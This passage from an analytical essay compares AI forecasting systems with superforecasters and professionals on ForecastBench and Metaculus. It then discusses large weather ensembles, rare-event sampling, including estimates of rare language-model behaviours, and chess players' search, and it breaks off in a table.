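In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, which the organisers take from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

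The top system, from the company Cassi AI, writes subquestions and search queries, filters what it finds, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. The institute tested whether this system and the superforecasters are equally accurate, and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41. This means that if they were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur 41% of the time. The p-values for the best entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it, because they are also consistent with a modest difference in either direction.

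AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, was sceptical. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the institute's own examples of market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can largely answer these two questions using sports databases and climate records.

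The human scores are also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered later ones. To compare them, the institute adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due. On the 57 market questions settled since, the superforecasters averaged 0.083 and the market averaged 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017 (lower is better). Cassi's is −0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.040 to −0.006, which includes the superforecasters' score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that each layer of adjustment adds uncertainty. The institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and in July it planned a new round with superforecasters for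 the autumn.

### Bots and the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench see a recent market price for each market question, so a bot could score well by copying it. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), compared 527 entries with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because a few of 527 entries will look good by luck.

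Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that the forecasters were given, but the test uses the price on the day the forecast was due. The price they were given was ten days older and less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077. The test is therefore harder than it sounds, at least for bots that couldn't look up the newer price themselves. Most bots still did poorly. On the published leaderboard, 75% of entries scored no better than the older price would have, and 88% no better than the newer one.

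The institute also runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, their typical score, converted back to the Brier scale, was about 0.235, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, their score was about 0.10, still worse than the 0.085 or so that copying the price would have earned. The models' forecasts differed from the price even though they had no access to news and so had little basis for departing from it.

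The market price is hard to beat, however, because it already combines what many people know. The superforecasters saw the price too, and their lead over it also stops being statistically significant after the correction for 527 tests. Without the correction, the p-value is 0.017 for their lead and 0.004 for Cassi's. Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is appropriate for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument holds for the superforecasters but is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled out Cassi's system for doing so well on the same benchmark.

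About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, meaning traders thought the outcome was nearly certain. On these questions, a forecaster who found an overlooked way for the unlikely outcome to happen would usually gain very little. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can find such possibilities.

### Professionals against bots

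Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which professionals and bots answer the same questions without seeing each other's forecasts. Its Spring 2026 contest ran from January to April. Ten professionals, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that time.

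Metaculus then combined the forecasts into one for each side, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It picked the ten bots for the team by their scores on other questions, so that luck on the 99 shared ones couldn't earn a bot its place. For each question, the bot team's head-to-head score was

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the professionals gave to it).

If the professionals gave 80% to the actual outcome and the bots gave 79%, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.79/0.80) = −1.26, which is almost exactly their average for the whole spring contest. The last column of the table converts each average in the same way.

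| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent if professionals gave 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 80% |

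*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, and the interval in the table follows from that figure. The spring p-value of 0.247 is not directly comparable because it comes from a one-sided test of whether the professionals were better, while the summer test was two-sided and counted differences in either direction. Doubling the spring figure to match gives 0.49, so neither deficit is clearly different from zero. The summer score is closer to zero but also less certain, and the change between the two contests could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

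In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a wider margin. The bots were behind on the 63 yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and the 9 multiple-choice questions (−5.02), and ahead on the 21 numerical ones (+3.47). These groups are small, so the pattern may not last.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In a combined ranking, professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four. The summer result is more impressive because the contest had ten professionals and 274 bots, so luck alone would tend to put a bot at the top.

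Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a looser contest with about fifty questions a season. According to Astral Codex Ten, humans came first and second in the Spring 2026 Cup, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, while the summer Cup was still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. Robert de Neufville (2026) reports these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* but compares them to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen.

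Rankings in the Cup also depend on how many questions people answer. One of Metaculus's own simple bots ranked 33rd in the spring, both among all 1,130 people (the top 3%) and among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, according to Metaculus's review of its research (2026).

### What the more accurate bots do differently

Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots, which share one prompt of about 30 lines and differ mainly in the language model they use. The prompt tells the model to note how much time is left and what would happen if nothing changed. The model then briefly describes one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes", and gives a probability. Each bot does this five times and combines the answers.

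This is hardly wide exploration, yet a bot of this kind won the bot contest in early 2025, and another came second out of 96 in the next. By Spring 2026 the best of them was 18th out of 173, behind bots with more elaborate software. Alexander estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. So the extra software seems to help, but it includes better search, more models and more checking as well as any extra scenarios.

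Models also forecast better when they reasoned for longer. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and a longer-reasoning version, and the longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, that would happen once in 256 times, but the pairs answered the same questions, so they were not fully independent. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against other Metaculus bots when it reasoned for longer and 4.6 in its standard version. The comparison doesn't show whether the longer-reasoning versions did better because they thought of more ways for events to go or for other reasons, such as reading the fine print more carefully or correcting their arithmetic.

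The most direct evidence on scenarios comes from a survey of bot builders that Metaculus ran after the Spring 2026 contest. Metaculus compared their answers about their methods with their bots' average scores. About 40 bots had answered enough contest questions to be included. A correlation of +1 would mean that a feature of a bot's method and its score rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

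| Feature of the bot | Correlation with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Used GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | +0.42 | 0.007 |
| Checked similar questions or markets | +0.34 | 0.031 |
| Extracted text from web pages | +0.33 | 0.032 |
| Researched subquestions | +0.24 | 0.129 |
| Made more model calls per question | +0.20 | 0.209 |
| Calculated base rates explicitly | +0.02 | 0.907 |
| Considered or categorised future scenarios | −0.10 | 0.518 |
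| Combined several forecasts | −0.19 | 0.236 |

Metaculus tested 33 features, and four had a p-value below 0.05. One or two probably would have even if none of the features mattered, and none of the four remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The slight negative correlation for scenarios (−0.10) is almost no evidence that they do harm. With 41 bots, its 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to +0.21, which is consistent with a moderately harmful effect or a modestly helpful one. If the true correlation were +0.3, a survey of this size would miss it about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, Metaculus would need nearly 200 bots.

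Even a larger survey would have trouble separating cause from effect, because people who build bots choose their own methods, and someone with a weak bot may add a scenario step to try to improve it. The last row of the table shows how the correlations can mislead. Combining several forecasts has a more negative correlation than considering scenarios does, yet Alur and colleagues found in a direct test that averaging ten forecasts beat using one. The question about scenarios was also yes-or-no, so a bot that wrote two scenarios would count the same as one that wrote two thousand.

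Comparing the spring survey with the one from Fall 2025 shows how unstable such correlations are:

| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Hours spent developing the bot | +0.08 | +0.32 |
| Calculating base rates | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
| Capping very high and low forecasts | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |

The autumn survey also contains the best-known figure in favour of doing more work per question. Prize winners made about 28 model calls, against 7 for the others (p = 0.022). Metaculus had answers from 29 winners and only 10 non-winners, so the second figure rests on very few people. The winners typically divided their calls between research, forecasting, criticism and combining the results. Twenty-eight calls are far too few to examine thousands of scenarios separately, and they seem to reflect careful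 research more than a search through unlikely scenarios.

Adding more bots is another way to widen a search, but in these contests it worsened scores after a point. In the summer contest, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the best ten scored −0.26. If the professionals gave 80% to what happened, those scores would correspond to 71% for the full team and almost 80% for the best ten. In the spring contest, the best single bot scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores then fell steadily as teams grew, levelling off at about 50 bots.

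The correlated errors described earlier explain why the gains stopped, but accuracy fell because the added bots were weaker and the median gave the 200th-best bot the same weight as the best one. A single strong forecaster that considered many scenarios, and correctly ignored the irrelevant ones, wouldn't have this problem. But the result is evidence against the idea that having many opinions makes up for poor judgment about each.

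To isolate the effect of imagining scenarios, researchers would have to run the same model on the same questions with and without an instruction to imagine them. Metaculus's prompt experiments vary other instructions, and their results are not encouraging for clever prompts in general. In two experiments, prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse than others. A prompt that an automated search had tuned for GPT-4.1 looked better in testing but scored 2.76 points per question in a live contest, against 4.71 for the ordinary prompt. The test closest to scenario generation had a model answer as several different personalities and combined the results. According to Metaculus's review, this brought little or no improvement in one informal trial and one experiment with 30 questions. These tests are small, and answering as different personalities isn't the same as considering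 different scenarios.

De Neufville instead attributes the bots' success to how quickly they can do research. He used to think that AI would struggle because it lacks people's feel for how things tend to go, but he now thinks that human forecasters often rely on judgment only because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from files published by Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. This is a form of wide search, but for facts about the present. Sotala's argument included this kind of search too, when he imagined an AI researching many factors in parallel. The contests so far give no clear support to the stronger claim that an AI gains by examining huge numbers of unlikely futures.

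### Whether people and machines share a ceiling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple software tools. They think much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance in the events themselves, and that trained people are already near the limit of possible accuracy. If so, a superintelligence would gain very little on these questions by examining many more scenarios.

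On this view, the bots' scores should rise to the human level and then stay there. If there is room above that level, they should keep rising. The results near zero in two contests fit either case, because scores that keep rising must also pass through zero.

The pace of improvement is only slightly more informative about whether the bots have reached a ceiling. They gained about 10 points in the 18 months between the first contest in 2024 and Spring 2026, which implies about 2 more by the summer. They gained 1, which is consistent with that pace because the difference between the spring and summer scores has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Measured from mid-2025, they gained about 19 points by Spring 2026, or about 2 a month, which implies another 8 by the summer. That faster pace would make a gain of 1 look like a ceiling, but it is probably exaggerated because the mid-2025 contest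 was the bots' worst.

A small lead over people would also be hard to detect. Suppose the bots were 2 points better on average, which is like giving 81.6% to what happened when the professionals give 80%. If scores varied between questions as much as they did in the spring contest, which had 99 questions, Metaculus would need about 650 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this lead.

ForecastBench gives a little more reason to expect further improvement. In October 2025, its organisers extrapolated the trend and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. They also warned that the last part of the gap might be the hardest to close. AI probably reached parity in July 2026, four months before the central estimate, so progress did not obviously slow as the gap narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute says the superforecasters'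 median is only a human reference point and that AI systems may pass it. Cassi's nominal lead is far too small to show that one has.

None of these contests tests Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, which was about geopolitics, because the contests also include questions about car deliveries, temperatures and share prices. The bots' only lead in the spring was on numerical questions, where patient work with data probably matters most. AI could therefore lead in economic statistics but face a ceiling on accuracy in geopolitics, and the average could look like parity.

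Human forecasts are changing too, because professional forecasters use language models. In an experiment with 991 people that Metaculus cites, using an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. If people keep using AI for the research it does well, human and AI forecasters could stay equally accurate for years without being near any limit that chance sets on accuracy. The prediction would then be correct, but for a different reason from the one given.

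The prediction that bots and human professionals share a ceiling on accuracy has held so far, but it has not faced a test it was likely to fail. A good test would compare teams of professionals with the best bots on several hundred geopolitical questions whose answers are uncertain. Repeated wins for the bots by 5 or 10 points would be strong evidence against a shared ceiling, while repeated ties as the underlying models kept improving would support it.

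### Unlikely events that forecasters missed

Progress in AI itself has been much harder to forecast. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In September, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. If the solution is correct, the 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a logarithmic score of 3.0.

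A single miss proves little, but it is evidence in favor of forecasters who gave the outcome a higher probability. If one forecaster gave an event a 5% chance and another gave it 30%, and the event happened, that outcome was six times as probable on the second forecaster's view. There were several misses in the same direction, which is more worrying than a single miss.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts for the two tests in the table were higher than most people's.

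| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
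| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

These misses, like those in the Olympiad forecasts in 2025, largely share one cause. Alexander says that every year top human and AI forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is hard to explain as bad luck. He also says that some experts see no special problem with forecasting AI.

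Considering more scenarios would not have prevented the forecasters' miss on the Millennium Problems, because the question named the outcome. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had already predicted such a breakthrough in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". The forecasters knew of the scenario but gave it too low a probability, as did Todd, who put it at 7% by the end of 2027.

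Todd attributes his errors to how he thought progress worked. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. He also misread early gains on a test. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4%, which is a doubling, is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts became more accurate once he corrected both mistakes, at the end of 2025. Neither correction required him to imagine more futures, and a forecaster with the same mistaken beliefs could have written ten thousand scenarios and still given too little probability to all the fast ones.

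Wide exploration might have helped indirectly, if searching for routes to a solution had led someone to notice how quickly the relevant abilities were improving. But giving more weight to dramatic scenarios in general would have made other forecasts less accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by the autumn of 2026, and by his account they were right.

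## Exploring the tails when a good simulator exists

Weather forecasting provides much better evidence for wide exploration than the forecasting contests do, because meteorologists have a simulator, a program that calculates how a system will develop from its current state. They can run it thousands of times from slightly different starting points and count how often something happens. The simulator produces the scenarios and the count provides an estimate of their probability, so nobody has to think of each scenario or guess how likely it is.

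### Ensemble weather forecasts

Weather forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, because their measurements contain errors and gaps. Small differences in the starting state grow over the following days, so weather centres run their model many times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the measurements. If a storm hits a city in 15 of 50 runs, its estimated probability is 30%. The spread of the runs shows how uncertain the forecast is.

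The runs also contain information that their average would hide. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) shows ensemble forecasts of 2025's Typhoon Bualoi from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A few days ahead, the predicted positions had separated into distinct clusters. The average of two clusters can be a place where hardly any run puts the storm.

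Conventional weather models solve the equations of physics on a grid covering the globe, which takes so much computing that weather centres usually stop at 50 to 100 runs. That is enough for most purposes, but a one-in-a-thousand event will be missing from a set of 50 runs about 95% of the time.

### From 50 runs to 7,424

AI weather models learn from decades of records how the atmosphere changes from one moment to the next, and they run far faster than conventional models. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, used this speed to make 7,424 forecasts from each day of the summer of 2023, then the hottest on record. They trained 29 versions of one AI model and ran each version 15 days ahead from 256 slightly different starting states. Each day's forecasts took 45 minutes to run on 256 graphics processors. The summer's forecasts added up to 28,050 years of simulated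 weather.

A follow-up, *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026), reports how many of that summer's heat extremes fell outside the range of the runs. The table combines results from both papers. The small ensemble is either ECMWF's 50 runs or 58 runs of the AI model.

| Measure | Small ensemble | 7,424 runs |
|---|---|---|
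| Typical distance of the most extreme run from the average | 2 standard deviations | 4 standard deviations |
| Heat extremes outside the range of the runs | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Chance of extreme heat in Shreveport, Louisiana, in one forecast | 17% (95% interval 8.6% to 28%) | 18% (17.1% to 18.9%) |
| Error over all temperatures | – | less than about 5% lower |
| Error on occasions when extreme heat occurred | – | about 20% lower |

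A wider range will always contain more of what happens, and a forecaster who predicted anything from −50°C to 60°C would never miss. The huge ensemble's 0.6% would therefore be little evidence of skill if it came from exaggerating the extremes. But Mahesh and colleagues found that the ensemble's overall accuracy was slightly better than that of 58 runs of the same model, and its probabilities were about as reliable. Exaggerated extremes would have made both worse. The same check matters for the last row of the table, because a score that counts only the hot occasions would reward a forecaster who always predicted heat.

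The 5.8% and 0.6% come from different models as well as ensembles of different sizes. But when Mahesh and colleagues drew smaller ensembles from their 7,424 runs, misses became rarer as the ensemble grew, so size explains at least part of the improvement.

Some of the remaining misses probably come from model error, the difference between how a forecaster's model behaves and how the world behaves. If the simulator were perfect, the real temperature would be like one more run, hotter than all 50 others in one case in 51 (2%) and hotter than all 7,424 others in one case in 7,425 (0.013%). Counting cold misses as well would double these figures. Even compared with the doubled figure, the huge ensemble's 0.6% is more than 20 times too high, and running the same model more times would do little to fix that.

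The overall error barely fell because 58 runs already estimate most probabilities fairly well. If the true chance of extreme heat is p, estimating it from n independent runs adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected Brier score. For the 18% chance in Shreveport, the added error is 0.0025 with 58 runs and 0.00002 with 7,424. A large gain in the tail hardly affects the score, as with the neglected routes to an event.

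The gain could still matter to someone who has to prepare. On 23 August 2023, Kansas City had a temperature of about 34°C with very high humidity. None of ECMWF's 50 forecast runs from ten days earlier reached both values, but some of the 7,424 did. Others showed no heatwave, or a hotter and drier one that would have been worse for crops and raised the risk of wildfires. The most accurate of the 7,424 runs also had an error up to 50% smaller than that of the most accurate run in a small ensemble. But forecasters couldn't have relied on that run, because they had no way to tell beforehand which one it would be.

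Statisticians can also estimate the tail from a small sample by using extreme value theory, which provides formulas for the shape that tails tend to have. They fit a formula to the highest values in the sample and extend it. Risser and colleagues did this with 58 runs, then compared the estimated 99.9th percentile of temperature with the one from all 7,424. The formula's estimate was about 0.25°C too low on average, which is close for less than 1% of the runs. But in some places it was too low by more than 1°C, and occasionally by 4°C, and its 95% uncertainty intervals were 2.7°C wide on average. Someone designing a hospital's cooling system for one town would have good reason to want the extra runs.

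### Record rainfall in simulated winters

Simulators can also estimate the chance of something that has never happened. In January 2014, rainfall in south-east England was 30% above the previous January record, and the Thames valley flooded. Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017) estimated how likely such records were in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*. They used climate model runs that the Met Office, the UK's weather service, had already made from starting dates between 1980 and 2015. The runs contained over 100 times as many winters as the real record of 35 years. The researchers named the method UNSEEN, short for "UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles".

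They first tested whether the simulated rain resembled real rain. They drew many series from the simulations, each as long as the real record, and calculated the average, spread, lopsidedness and tail weight of each. For south-east England, the real values all lay within the range that covered 95% of the simulated series. They used only regions that passed. This test can show that a simulator gets ordinary months wrong, but the 35-year record contains few extremes, so passing is weaker evidence that the simulator gets the most extreme months right.

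The simulations gave south-east England a 7% chance each winter of breaking the rainfall record for at least one of the months from October to March. The chance of a record in at least one of four English regions was 34%.

A base rate gives a rough answer without simulation. If the climate isn't changing, next January is as likely as each of the previous 35 to be the wettest of the 36, so it has a 1 in 36 chance of setting a record. For six independent months, the chance of at least one record is 1 − (35/36)⁶, or about 16%. The simulations could improve on this because they accounted for how high the existing records were.

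The simulations also gave rainfall amounts, which an engineer needs and this base rate doesn't provide. In the full set of runs, the month with a 1% chance each year had 205 to 210 mm of rain. Estimates based on only 35 simulated years at a time went as high as 234 mm. Only two months in the full set were that wet, which corresponds to a chance of 0.05%. Someone with a short record could have overestimated the risk of such a month by a factor of 20.

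Thompson and colleagues conclude that forecasters could have anticipated the rain of January 2014. But they chose the region after the flood, so this was not a forecast. They also warn that their results may be overconfident because they come from a single climate model. Simulating more winters with that model wouldn't reveal an error that all of its winters share. According to the Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall*, the British government still used the method in its National Flood Resilience Review, for which the Met Office estimated the risk of record rain over the next ten years.

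### Sampling the dangerous region

Plain simulation becomes expensive when an event is very rare. If the event has probability p and a researcher counts how often it happens in n independent runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√[(1 − p)/(np)].

Estimating an event's probability p with a relative standard error of 10% takes (1 − p)/(0.01p) independent simulation runs. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, that is about a million runs, of which about 100 contain the event.

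Importance sampling avoids most of this work by drawing more often from the dangerous region and then correcting for having done so. Suppose a river's level, in suitable units, follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a flood happens when it exceeds c = 3.72. The probability of a flood is then 1 in 10,000. The method takes three steps:

1. Draw levels from a normal distribution with an average of 3.72 instead of 0. About half of them are now floods.
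2. Give each flood at level x a weight, which is its density under the true distribution divided by its density under the shifted one. This works out as w(x) = e^(c²/2 − cx). A flood at level 4 has a weight of 0.00035, so it counts as about one 2,900th of a flood. Draws that aren't floods count as zero.
3. Average these values over all the draws.

The average is correct in expectation because each weight cancels the oversampling at its level. The number of draws needed depends on how much the values vary. Their expected square is e^(c²) × P(X > 2c), where X is a level from the true distribution. This is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁸, or 5.2 times the square of the true probability. The relative variance per draw is therefore about 5.2 − 1 = 4.2, compared with 9,999 for plain simulation. The typical relative error after n draws is √(4.2/n), so an error of 10% takes about 420 draws, compared with about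 a million for plain simulation.

Importance sampling saves work on a known danger, but it can miss one the researcher has overlooked. Suppose a very low level, below −3.72, is as likely as one above 3.72 and just as harmful. The true chance of harm is then 2 in 10,000, but draws centred on 3.72 would almost never include a very low level. The estimate would be about 1 in 10,000, and its apparent error would be so small that the researcher would have no reason to suspect that half the risk was missing.

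Researchers have adapted rare-event sampling to climate simulators, as in *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025). Another approach searches directly for a dangerous scenario. Hakim and Agrawal (*Gray Swan Factory*, 2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. Using an AI weather model, they calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would push the storm towards the US East Coast, where Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012. The altered storm followed a similar path to Sandy's and had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower, which usually means a stronger storm. They found similar scenarios for four other hurricanes. Emergency planners could use these scenarios, but this kind of search doesn't show how likely they are.

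### Rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem. A model that answers billions of requests a day will sometimes behave in ways that no test of a few thousand answers revealed. Developers do have one advantage over meteorologists, in that they can run the system itself instead of a simulation.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a language model produces a rare unwanted behaviour. They altered the model's internal activity to make the behaviour more common, collected answers from the altered version, and weighted each by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from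 500 answers, while plain sampling would usually find no cases in that many. The saving is much smaller than in the river example, probably because it is harder to direct sampling towards the rare cases when each sample is a whole text.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated instead. For each request in a limited test set, they estimated the probability p that an answer would show the unwanted behaviour, even if no answer had yet done so. They then converted p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score in a set of requests should rise by about the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In an invented example, the highest p is 0.06% among 100 requests and 1.1% among 1,000, so the highest score rises by 0.5, from −2.0 to −1.5. Two more rises of 0.5 bring it to −0.5 for 100,000 requests,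 which corresponds to a p of about 19%.

When Jones and colleagues predicted the risk among 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Even forecasts this imprecise could warn a developer about a problem that had not yet appeared. The method assumes that the test requests resemble those people send later. That is a strong assumption, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

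### Storms that the simulator has never seen

A simulator can explore only the tails it can represent. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with an AI weather model called FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained some versions on all weather records from 1979 to 2015, and others on the same records without any periods that contained strong tropical cyclones (roughly Categories 3 to 5). They then had both sets of models forecast 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

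One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day in 2023. The researchers made 255 forecasts with each kind of model by running five trained versions from each of 51 starting states. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full data reached the low central pressure of a Category 5 storm, though about a day late. In all 255 forecasts from models trained without the strong cyclones, the storm weakened at first and never reached that strength. Across the 20 storms, no forecast from these restricted models reached the lowest pressure that occurred. A few came closer only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

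The restricted models' smaller training set wasn't the cause. When Sun and colleagues removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones, the forecasts were about as good as with the full set. A user wouldn't have noticed the problem in ordinary use, because the restricted models forecast global weather and weaker cyclones as well as the others did.

The models did better if their training data included strong tropical cyclones from another region. Models trained without strong western Pacific cyclones, but with strong Atlantic ones, could still forecast some intense Pacific storms, and they did about as well as the fully trained models on 3 of the 13 tested there. Strong storms outside the tropics often have central pressures just as low, but including them in training didn't help in this way, probably because they work by a different mechanism. So a simulator may be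 able to represent an event that is new to a place if its training data include the same process elsewhere.

The experiment used one fairly early AI model, and newer ones are much better at forecasting where cyclones will go. Chalumeau and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with FGN, an ensemble model from Google DeepMind. FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. But it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. FGN first trained on records that also understate cyclone winds, and later training on better data did not fully remove the bias. Physics-based models have also kept an advantage for record-breaking weather, according to a 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the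 Past* (2026).

Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts have nonetheless been very successful. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model can give an extra day of warning, because its three-day forecasts are about as accurate as earlier two-day ones. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry found that by early September it had predicted the paths of that year's storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. Jessica Meszaros reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that in October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's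 model forecast the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there.

FGN's success doesn't seem to come from running far more scenarios. The newest experimental version that Lowry describes uses 64 runs, about as many as a conventional ensemble. The quality of the runs appears to have mattered more than their number, at least for predicting a storm's path. FGN's record also doesn't show whether it would pass the unseen-cyclone test, because its training data included strong cyclones.

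### When more runs help

Large ensembles work well for weather partly because its dynamics are well known. The laws that govern the air don't change, and the models either solve equations based on them or learn their effects from decades of detailed records. Runs also take little compute. Risser and colleagues say a 15-day forecast with their AI model takes about a minute, so looking further into the tail is easy once the model exists.

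Frequent feedback matters just as much, because it shows whether the runs can be trusted. Mahesh and colleagues could compare forecasts from 92 days with the temperatures that followed worldwide. With only a handful of outcomes, they couldn't have told a good ensemble from one that exaggerated the heat. But the feedback has to include events like the ones in question. The restricted versions of FourCastNet would have passed daily checks on ordinary weather for years and still failed at the first Category 5 storm.

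Few of the political questions in forecasting tournaments meet these conditions. Nobody has reliable equations for how a coalition government behaves, and tournaments supply far fewer outcomes to learn from than the weather does. A forecaster could easily have a language model write ten thousand stories about a government's next year and count those in which the government falls. If it fell in 2,000, the statistical margin of error would be less than one percentage point, but only as an estimate of how often the model writes such stories. The government's real chance of falling could be very different.

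## What a wider search adds when choosing moves and plans

A forecaster who thinks of one more unlikely scenario changes the forecast by at most that scenario's probability. Someone choosing what to do can gain much more from one more option, because a good enough option replaces all the others. A wider search may therefore help with planning even where it hardly improves forecasts. The clearest evidence comes from board games, where researchers can count how many positions a player examines.

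### Chess masters and chess programs

To learn why chess masters find good moves that weaker players overlook, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had players think aloud while they chose a move (*Thought and Choice in Chess*, 1978; first published in Dutch in 1946). Even grandmasters seldom considered more than 100 continuations, and they examined about as many positions as amateurs did.

In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated de Groot's experiment with one of the original positions and 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four skill levels.

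| Level | Positions examined | First moves considered | Average depth (single moves ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 58 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Experts | 58 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
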